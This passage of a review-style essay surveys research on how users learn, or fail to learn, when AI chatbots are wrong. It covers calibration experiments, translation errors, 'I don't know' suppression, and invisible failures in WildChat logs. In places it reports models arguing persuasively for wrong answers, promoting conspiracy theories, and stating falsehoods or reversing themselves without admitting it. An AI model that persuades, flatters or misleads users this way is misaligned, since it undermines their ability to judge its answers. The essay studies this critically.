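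In the fifth chat, the model argued against whichever correct answer the student had been most confident about. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

| | AI right in the first four chats | AI wrong in the first four chats |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Among students who did not see the correct answers, the difference was not statistically significant, so four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect. These students may have partly noticed the errors. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students gave the always-wrong assistant a higher rating for how often it was wrong (4.0 out of 7, versus 3.0 for the reliable one), but it persuaded them just as often.

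Feedback had a drawback. It correctly taught these students that the model was reliable, but 67% of them then abandoned a right answer in favour of the model's wrong one. Knowing how much to trust the model in general did not help them recognise the one answer they should have doubted.

Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to argue for wrong answers, so these percentages don't carry over to everyday use. The rows can still be compared, because the researchers assigned students to them at random. Jones and colleagues also found that trust tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, rather than start low and build up. In a later experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first chat. A new user who gets no feedback may therefore keep trusting an AI only because she trusted it at the start.

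### Which error boundaries people can learn

Even with feedback, some patterns of failure are easier to learn than others. In the 2019 Marvin experiments, Bansal and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the rule behind the errors is short and always holds. The correct verdicts on the objects were random, so to earn money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed. Each condition had 25 workers.

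Workers earned more when all of Marvin's errors fit one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they fit two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible explanations for each error. Even a short rule took time to learn. The worker who at first overlooked the small blue circles made most of her mistakes before round 45.

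To test the effect of consistency, the researchers varied how often Marvin failed on objects that fitted the rule and on those that didn't. When it failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted and on none of the others, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to half.

The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's verdict on an object outside the rule was worth 4 cents in the first three conditions. In the fourth it was worth only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so workers who stopped trusting Marvin altogether lost very little. However, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam, which probably makes learning look better than it was. Chatbots most resemble the fourth condition, because they fail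 more on some tasks but can fail on any.

People can learn an inconsistent pattern when they know which cue to use. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants judged over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, using only the confidence it reported, and were told the result immediately. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. This pattern was unusually easy, since someone who knew it perfectly would have scored 97%.

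In another version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants still did little better than guessing in the last 20 rounds. In the other versions, fewer than 15% failed to learn. Many people can adjust a belief that is roughly right, such as how much to discount an AI's confidence, but they find it much harder to reverse one that is backwards, even with a chance to learn in every round.

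### Learning where speech translation fails

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, used real translation errors, whereas Marvin's errors followed an invented rule. Their 45 participants heard passages of spoken French and read English translations by Whisper, a widely used speech translation system. Each passage came with a multiple-choice question, which a second AI, Mistral-7B, would answer from the English text. Participants could accept each translated sentence or pay to replace it with a professional translation.

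A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence replaced, so replacing one of four sentences left nine points and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer lost six points. Mistral could answer every question correctly from a perfect translation, so its mistakes came from errors in Whisper's translation. Participants had to find the sentence that mattered, which requires a better understanding of the system than judging a translation's overall quality.

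Whisper's errors led Mistral to a wrong answer on 11 of the 16 passages. Participants scored 45 on average, while someone who accepted everything would have scored −6 (5 × 12 − 11 × 6). A perfect score would have been 159 (5 × 12 + 11 × 9) if every passage had four sentences and each faulty passage needed a single replacement.

Participants who spoke fluent or intermediate French made better choices as they went on. Their "regret", the difference between the best possible score on a passage and their actual score, fell over the 16 passages. Regret rose for the 13 participants with only basic French, because they replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. They knew that something had gone wrong but had little way of working out what.

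What participants learned depended on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Change in regret with practice |
|---|---|
| Incomplete or unnatural English | Fell quickly |
| Unclear speech or similar-sounding words | Fell quickly |
| Rare words and names | Little change, but already low for most participants |
| Errors linked to the topic | Little change, and the highest on average |

Whisper did worse on sports than on science, and most of the faulty passages were about sports. Participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other, but hardly used the topic as a clue. Han and colleagues suspect that people did not recognise the topic without a label. Topic was also less useful than the other clues, because it doesn't show which sentence to replace. When participants wrote down what they had learned to look for, they most often mentioned unnaturally literal translation. So they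 mainly learned to spot errors they could see in the English or hear in the recording, which would not have helped them catch a smooth, complete sentence with the wrong meaning.

One group of participants saw Whisper's transcript of the French and averaged 49.8 points, compared with 46.9 for those without help. Another group saw likely errors highlighted. They got the most questions right, 70% compared with 65%, but averaged only 38.5 points because they often replaced whatever was highlighted, whether or not it affected the answer. Each group had only 15 people, so small differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference was among intermediate French speakers, who averaged 56.7 points with the transcript and 30.0 without help.

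The study had no group that played without seeing results, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how the game works, such as finding out that one replacement is usually enough. It also covered only one language and a system from 2022. Newer systems may make fewer of the clumsy errors that participants learned to catch.

### What everyday use lacks

The participants who learned in these experiments got quick, accurate feedback on whether the AI had been right. They did similar tasks many times, with a system whose pattern of errors stayed the same.

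Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides a poor cover letter, and some questions about history or relationships never get a settled answer. People can also easily blame late results on the wrong cause. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studied this in a game where players had to follow some of an AI's suggestions and override others, though it inferred their reasoning only from their moves.

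The feedback users get is often too favourable, because an error that nobody notices looks like a success. If a chatbot gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong and its user catches five, her experience will suggest that it is right 95% of the time, and using it more will make her more confident in that figure. Some tasks give better feedback. A programmer who runs code sees at once if it crashes, but may not notice if it gives a wrong result.

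People also repeat the same kind of task less often outside the laboratory. Participants in the delegation experiment had 60 rounds to learn about only two kinds of mathematics problem. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe, a lease and a rash in one evening gets feedback at most once on each, and may not ask about a lease again for a year.

By then she may be using a different model. Bansal and colleagues describe a companion study in which an update made an AI more accurate but made its users' results worse, because the new version failed in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. This can happen under Marvin's payments. Suppose the old version is right on 80 objects out of 100, and a worker knows exactly which ones. She accepts those 80 verdicts and earns $3.20. The new version is right on 90 objects but wrong on five of those 80. If she keeps accepting the same 80 verdicts,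 she earns 75 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 220 cents, or $2.20. She could earn $3.60 once she learned the new pattern, if she had time to learn it before the next update.

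## Judging answers by fluency, length and stated confidence

Users can see how a chatbot's answer reads, but they seldom find out whether its earlier answers were right. Many trust an answer more if it is fluent, detailed or assured. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a ChatGPT user who said that the more explanation it provided, the more they could rely on its answer.

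It is sensible to judge people's answers by fluency, length and stated confidence. Someone who knows little about tenancy law will usually give a short or hesitant answer to a question about a lease, because most people find it hard to bluff at length. A chatbot can write three fluent paragraphs about a clause whether or not it has the law right. Clumsy English helped people find errors in Whisper's speech translations, but chatbots rarely write clumsily, even when they are wrong.

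### Confidence that readers cannot see

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and these probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested how much of that information reaches a reader.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. To measure a model's confidence, they took the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to one. A model that chose C with a scaled probability of 0.46 had a confidence of 46%. For trivia questions, which had no lettered options, they showed GPT-4o mini its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

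In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations of their answers. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions came from a set of 350 for each multiple-choice model or a set of 336 trivia questions. The table compares people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which they did not see. A lower calibration error is better, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

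| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Given one right answer and one wrong one, people had more confidence in the right one only about 60% of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% of the time. Knowing the subject did not clearly help. For GPT-3.5, people who thought they would get more than half the questions on a topic right scored 0.600, and the others scored 0.579. Many of the ChatGPT users whom Gaba and colleagues interviewed said they could spot errors in subjects they knew, but this experiment is a weak test of that claim because it included few real experts and relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge.

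The calibration gap is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone with the right amount of trust for ordinary trivia would have looked overconfident in the experiment. The choice of questions is less of a problem for the discrimination scores, which depend on how people rank the answers, not on their average confidence.

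### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each answer. Each version said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long version had 115 words, a typical short one had 34, and one without an explanation had about nine, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

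People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long, at a hundred words. But their scores for telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to be evidence of a real effect. Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wordings regardless of how confident the model was.

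Most participants didn't know enough to check the reasoning. A physicist might well find the mistake in an explanation of a collision between two carts, and would then be better off with the long version. For people who can't check the reasoning, length is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

The researchers suggest two reasons why models write such convincing explanations of wrong answers. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Once a model has given an answer, it may also produce whatever text best fits that answer.

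### Wording matched to the model's confidence

People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". So the researchers asked what would happen if a chatbot's wording always matched its internal confidence.

They reanalyzed the second experiment instead of building such a chatbot, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when its confidence was 65% or less, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. In these cases, people's discrimination rose to 0.694 for GPT-3.5 (closing about 65% of the gap between people and the model), 0.652 for PaLM2 (about 35%) and 0.689 for GPT-4o mini (about 51%). Calibration also improved, and for GPT-4o mini people's estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

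These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.649, which closes about 37% of the gap. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure, and the improvements were similar to those in the main experiment.

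Asking a model to sound unsure can also introduce new mistakes. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter version, it expressed doubt about the right answer and then gave a wrong one. Such doubt is worth heeding only if it reflects the model's confidence rather than an instruction, so its value to readers depends on whether developers can train models to state their confidence accurately.

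Better judgments of the AI did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy, because people who recognised a doubtful answer still didn't know the right one. Outside an experiment, they could look it up or ask someone.

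### Friendly and persuasive answers

A conversational manner can make false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got a highly conversational reply found it more credible than those who got a less conversational one.

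Liao and Sundar also tested ways of getting people to check replies. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the reply, and some of them had to click it to continue. The icon on its own did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice did so, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the optional button probably caused only part of the drop in their trust.

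Every reply in this experiment was false, so any change that lowered trust counted as an improvement. A plainer style might make people just as suspicious of good medical advice, which the experiment couldn't detect. The effect of a friendly tone may also depend on the kind of friendliness. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that they were less susceptible to a chatbot's invented facts when it was polite.

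People may not reliably tell a good argument from a bad one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them.

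Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. The false arguments also became much less effective when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information. This suggests that the false arguments worked largely because of false supporting claims, which a reader can't recognise from how an argument sounds.

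### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know an answer when an AI offers them one. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

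In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some must have accepted the AI's wrong answer in place of a right one they already had or would have reached. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

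These participants lost nothing by copying the AI's guess, so copying made sense even if they doubted the guess. In three of the experiments, the researchers therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither if they declined to answer. The table shows the results of one of these experiments, which had 843 participants. Those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payments with every question.

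| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People were a little more careful when money was at stake, asking for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. Even so, at these rates, a typical participant would lose 36 cents over the six questions with access to the AI and 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

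Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. When it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake and from 39% to 7% when money was.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to reply, but their results could also occur with an unchanged threshold. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering produces a gain on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with money at stake averaged 38 out of 100 without the AI and 74 with it. Someone who used a 50% threshold in both cases would often decline to answer without the AI and usually answer with it. Their mistake would then be in how much they believed the AI rather than in how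 they decided whether to answer.

The researchers also argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants couldn't have known that the questions were chosen to defeat the AI, and chatbots answer most ordinary trivia correctly. The experiments therefore measure how readily people defer to an AI, not how deferring usually affects their accuracy. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the experiments' questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants might have done better with one of these models than they did alone. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

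### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Kim and colleagues looked for features of answers that might help people reject wrong ones. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT-4o to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. Its first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with that answer in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.2 out of 7, about the same as when they agreed with a correct answer.

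When people repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, they changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, though a chatbot can be just as consistent when it is wrong.

In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The other two show how many questions they would get right if Theta were right half the time, as it was here, or nine times in ten, assuming they followed it just as readily.

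| What came with the answer | Followed when Theta was right | Followed when Theta was wrong | Right overall if Theta is right 50% of the time | Right overall if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Without explanations or sources, people followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. That helps if an AI is nearly always right, but it doesn't help anyone spot the wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

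Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it did not. They could have relied on this cue more, since three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction and none of the 12 explanations of right answers did.

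The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence. Of the 21 explanations without one, 12 (57%) supported right answers, only slightly more than the 50% a reader could assume before reading anything. The contradictions also came from just three questions, which may have differed in other ways. The researchers produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT to defend a false answer, so it may have contradicted itself more often than it does when it makes a mistake unprompted.

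Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, participants were right about 20% of the time. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so reading the sources may not explain the difference.

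The links in this experiment were also better than many that users see. They were real and relevant, with mostly accurate content, so a reader could discover that a source contradicted the answer. Sohn (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that about 25% of ChatGPT's citations do not support its answer, and that citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. Users who check a citation and find a mismatch trust the answer much less.

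Length, polish and a friendly tone are poor reasons for a reader who doesn't know the subject to believe an answer. A contradiction is a good reason to doubt it, and a source is some reason to believe it once the reader has opened the source and found the claim there. An "I am not sure" can be useful, but only from a chatbot whose stated confidence matches how likely it is to be right.

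## Failures in logged conversations that users do not report

In the experiments on fluent wrong answers, researchers chose the questions and knew which answers were wrong. Logs of real conversations show how people react when a chatbot fails at something they wanted done. In one version of *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof found that ChatGPT failed to do what the user asked in 29,640 of 168,563 English conversations from 2023 and 2024, or 18%. In 78% of those 29,640 conversations, the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The other 22% had visible failures, where the user did give a sign, such as complaining or correcting the chatbot.

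A company that counted only the conversations in which users object would find 6,582 failures, or about 4 in every 100 conversations. The AI model that labelled the conversations found 18 in every 100.

### How an AI model labelled the conversations

The conversations come from WildChat, whose anonymous users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took 55% of its English conversations and removed explicit material, requests too unclear to classify, attempts to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards, and requests that ChatGPT immediately refused. Reviewing the rest by hand was not feasible, because some contain long stretches of code, switch between languages or assume deep knowledge of pop culture. Potts and Sudhof found that checking even one conversation thoroughly could take extensive research.

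A single AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the quality of each conversation and tagged any of 28 signals it found, such as a contradiction, a repeated request or a failure to do what the user asked. The failures were then sorted by applying fixed rules to the tags. For example, a failure was classed as visible if the user had openly objected. Otherwise, its type depended on the remaining tags.

The human checks were fairly light. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations alongside the model's labels and judged the labels good. They also said that the model caught problems they tended to overlook. They may well be right, but a reader who sees the label first is more likely to agree with it. They also had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 label 2,000 of the conversations. Opus produced much the same mix of failure types, while GPT-5.2 more often labelled a failure without identifying its type.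 Opus also re-examined 1,038 of the original failures and confirmed 93%. This check used one Claude model to review another's labels and could reveal only false alarms, because it left out the conversations labelled as successes.

### Eight types of invisible failure

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types. Apart from the one about murder statistics, the examples in this table are invented.

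| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The answer wanders from the request or adds things nobody asked for | A request for three café names produces an essay on branding |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false as fact, and the user accepts it | A user plans around a wrong tax deadline |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is competent but meets a different need | Someone who wants to leave a gym contract early learns how to leave when it ends |
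| Death spiral | The conversation goes round in circles | Each "shorter" version of a speech is as long as the last |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses itself without admitting it | Baltimore has the most gun murders, then Chicago has the most homicides |
| Walkaway | The user stops writing with the problem unsolved | Generic advice about a printer gets no reply |
| Partial recovery | The chatbot fixes some of a failure | A corrected recipe leaves out the nuts but still has the wrong quantities |
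| Mystery failure | The user doesn't get what she wanted, and no other type explains why | A toast follows every instruction but is unusable |

One conversation can belong to several types. Drift was the most common invisible type, followed by the confidence trap, and each was more common than visible failures. Mystery failures, in which the annotator judged that a conversation had failed but found no particular fault in it, came third. Walkaways accounted for about 6%.

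The types matter for folk theories because many of them have little to do with how hard a question is. When Opus re-examined the failures, it attributed only 7% mainly to a lack of knowledge or skill, 58% mainly to how the chatbot behaved in the conversation, and 33% to both. The most common fault, in 79% of the failures, was writing an answer when the chatbot should have asked a question. In one case, a teacher wanted 75 words of directions for someone leading the first meeting of a school's professional learning community, a group of teachers who work together on their teaching. ChatGPT wrote a generic plan with a welcome and an icebreaker. It didn't ask about the group's grade, subject or purpose, and it went over the word limit.

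People who distrust chatbots on technical topics would not have expected trouble there, and their experience may not correct them. Opus attributed 20% of the visible failures to a lack of ability, compared with 1% to 5% of the failures in most invisible types. If people build their theories from the failures they react to, they will overestimate how often the chatbot doesn't know something and underestimate how often it misunderstands what they want.

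### What a user's silence means

It is hard to tell from a log what a user noticed. In the conversation about murder statistics, the user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. When the user asked for numbers, ChatGPT gave 348 homicides for Baltimore, and when the user then asked about Chicago, it gave 492. The user next asked which city had the most homicides, and ChatGPT answered Chicago without mentioning its first answer. The annotator labelled this a confidence trap, the type of failure in which the user accepts a false claim. But the user had quite possibly spotted the mistake, since they asked about Chicago and then repeated the original question in slightly different words.

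Other users may notice an error but have no reason to mention it. Someone who asked for a 50-word summary and got 100 words can delete half of them, and someone who doubts a date can look it up elsewhere. An invisible failure is therefore one that the user didn't report in the chat, whether or not they noticed it. The share that users missed must be smaller than 78%, though nobody knows by how much.

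Many users also sent no second message that could show their reaction. In the sample, 63.5% of conversations had only one request and one reply. In longer conversations, 54.7% of failures were invisible, compared with 78% overall. If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, these conversations must contain about 51% of all failures to produce the overall figure (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.547 = 0.78). They would then account for about 65% of the invisible failures.

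The 54.7% figure is the better measure of how often people don't object to a failure when they are still in the conversation. It is still high, and it overrepresents visible failures, because users who are unhappy with an answer have more reason to write again than users who are satisfied, whether or not the answer is right.

### How broad the definition of failure is

The 18% figure includes only conversations in which ChatGPT failed to do what the user asked. It may be too low even for those failures, because Potts and Sudhof designed the tagging to leave out doubtful cases.

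The annotator rated 16% of conversations as poor or worse and 37% as less than good, so the measured failure rate seems to depend heavily on where the line is drawn. The conversations in between were rated "acceptable", a category that included code in outdated syntax and a business analysis with invented citations. A user who passed that analysis on to her manager might consider it a failure, but a slightly wordy answer to a question about pasta is hardly a failure in the ordinary sense.

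Estimates of how often ChatGPT let people down in 2023 could reasonably range from about 16% to 37%. The invisible share of 78% applies only to failures to do what the user asked, and might differ for conversations that were merely acceptable.

### Practised users object more

The share of failures that stay invisible also depends on the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, the most recent of which were with GPT-4.1-mini. For each conversation, three AI models listed signals of quality, and Claude Opus 4.6 used their lists to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted. This method counts a sign of failure anywhere in the conversation, so its failure rates are not comparable with the 18%. Another AI model rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot,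 from minimal to high fluency, and very few conversations received the top rating.

Failures occurred in 64% of highly fluent users' conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent users. But only 22.1% of the highly fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least fluent. The table shows these rates applied to 100 conversations in each group.

| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
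|---|---|---|
| No failure | 76 | 36 |
| A failure, and the user reacted | 3 | 50 |
| A failure, and the user gave no sign | 21 | 14 |

Fluent users objected about 14 times as often as beginners, but annotators found that the chatbot failed them less than three times as often. A company that counted only objections would therefore overstate the gap. Much of the difference in failures comes from fluent users' harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for beginners. After Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity and conversation length, fluent users were more likely to succeed than beginners.

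If reactions are a rough guide to what people notice, the beginners would have noticed trouble in 3 conversations out of 100 and would think the chatbot almost always works, although it failed them about a quarter of the time. The fluent users would have a low but more accurate opinion of it.

But some of this difference is circular, because the model rated fluency from the same conversations. It looked for habits such as refining a request over several messages, and it counted passive acceptance against the user. Objecting to a bad answer therefore both makes the failure visible and raises the user's fluency rating. The rating also describes only one conversation, and the same person might challenge ChatGPT's answers about a grant application but accept its dinner suggestions. The researchers recommend teaching people to push back, but the data can't show that this would make them catch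 more errors.

In 2023, a long prompt for getting ChatGPT to write instructions for Midjourney, an image generator, went viral. The follow-up found it in 4,335 of the sampled conversations, all from before October 2024, or about a quarter of the sample for those months. The prompt seems to have worked badly with the models of the time. Another 1,654 conversations appear to come from an automated character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. The fluency figures exclude both groups. If the Midjourney prompt is as common in the main study's conversations, it could account for a good part of the failures there.

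### Whether newer models would fail in the same ways

The conversations in the main study date from May 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. Potts and Sudhof therefore had Opus assess whether each failure it re-examined would persist in a more capable model. Opus classified 94% as failures that would persist (4% definitely, 90% probably), mostly because they came from behaviors such as guessing instead of asking.

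One of the paper's examples shows a weakness in this forecast. A user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. ChatGPT answered that she generally would and described the Swedish system, but left out a minimum period of employment. Potts and Sudhof argue that a better model would probably still sound too sure. Even if it did, an answer that included the minimum period would be correct, and its confident tone would not harm the user. Opus identified a lack of knowledge or skill in 81% of confidence traps but still predicted that 97% of them would persist.

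The follow-up on fluency includes conversations up to July 2025, and Potts and Sudhof found much the same mix of failure types there as in the older sample. However, the two samples overlap, and the newest model in the follow-up, GPT-4.1-mini, is far less capable than today's best models. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of their remaining mistakes could be invisible, but neither study tested this.

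### What people complain about on Reddit

Public complaints, unlike conversation logs, contain only the failures that somebody noticed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments from November 2022 to June 2025 about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify the problems people described and sort them into seven categories from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a test on 200 entries, the model chose the same category as the researchers 87% of the time.

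| Category | Share of reported problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | 58% | Testimony in a legal case cited academic articles that do not exist |
| Accountability and transparency | 16% | A user could open the Gemini app only through the Play Store |
| Security and resilience | 9% | A little prompting got offensive answers out of DeepSeek |
| Safety | 6% | ChatGPT suggested turning off a website's security feature without mentioning the danger |
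| Fairness | 5% | ChatGPT hinted that a cancer patient's diet and exercise were to blame |
| Privacy | 4% | Gemini would not forget what it had stored about a user |
| Explainability | 1% | A chatbot gave no clear account of how it reached its answer |

The 58% is a share of complaints rather than conversations, so it can't be compared with the failure rates from WildChat. The kinds of failure are easier to compare, and both the complaints and the WildChat conversations include invented facts and misread requests. One Claude user complained of having to supply so much context that doing the job alone might have been as quick, a complaint that corresponds to ChatGPT's tendency to answer without asking clarifying questions.

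Some problems that users complain about could never be labeled as failures in a chat log. Outages and unanswered support emails leave no conversation to label. Users also grieved when an update changed the personality of a chatbot they had grown attached to, and someone could detect that change only by comparing conversations from before and after the update.

The complaints are likely to miss dull failures. Few people would write or read a post about a summary that was twice as long as it should have been. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, so the complaints usually came from threads that other people found interesting. A lawyer caught with fake citations makes a better story than a teacher with a bland meeting plan, even if bland plans are far more common. Someone who learns about chatbots from such stories will know about invented sources but may never think to check whether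 the chatbot answered their question. Reddit users also aren't typical of all chatbot users, and the researchers expect that older people and those who don't speak English are underrepresented.

Li and colleagues argue that performance failures are immediate and visible to users, while harms to privacy or fairness often stay hidden. The WildChat logs suggest that this overestimates how readily users notice performance failures, or at least that it is true only of those that reach Reddit. Complaints were most common in conversations about software development, where running the code can expose a mistake.

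But the Reddit posts also suggest that some users may notice failures without mentioning them in the conversation. Users described checking facts themselves and comparing answers from several chatbots to work out which was right. In a ChatGPT log, these users look the same as those who believed the first answer and ended the conversation.

Chat logs and user complaints don't record what people expected before they asked, and the experiments that do record predictions mostly use questions the researchers picked. No public dataset yet contains both a user's prediction for a task and the logged outcome of the same task. To collect one, researchers could ask volunteers, before some of their ordinary requests, how likely the chatbot is to get the task right. Afterwards, they could ask whether anything had gone wrong and have experts grade the reply. This would separate the errors people missed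 from those they fixed without reporting, and it would give calibration and discrimination scores for people's predictions about their own tasks. The questions might make volunteers more careful than usual, so the researchers would also need a comparison group that answered questions only at the end.

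## What programmers and users of agents expect and what they get

Researchers have asked programmers to predict how long each job would take, then timed the work. Chat logs also give clues to what programmers believe, because someone who asks a chatbot for something it can't do may well think it can.

### Requests that a chatbot could not carry out

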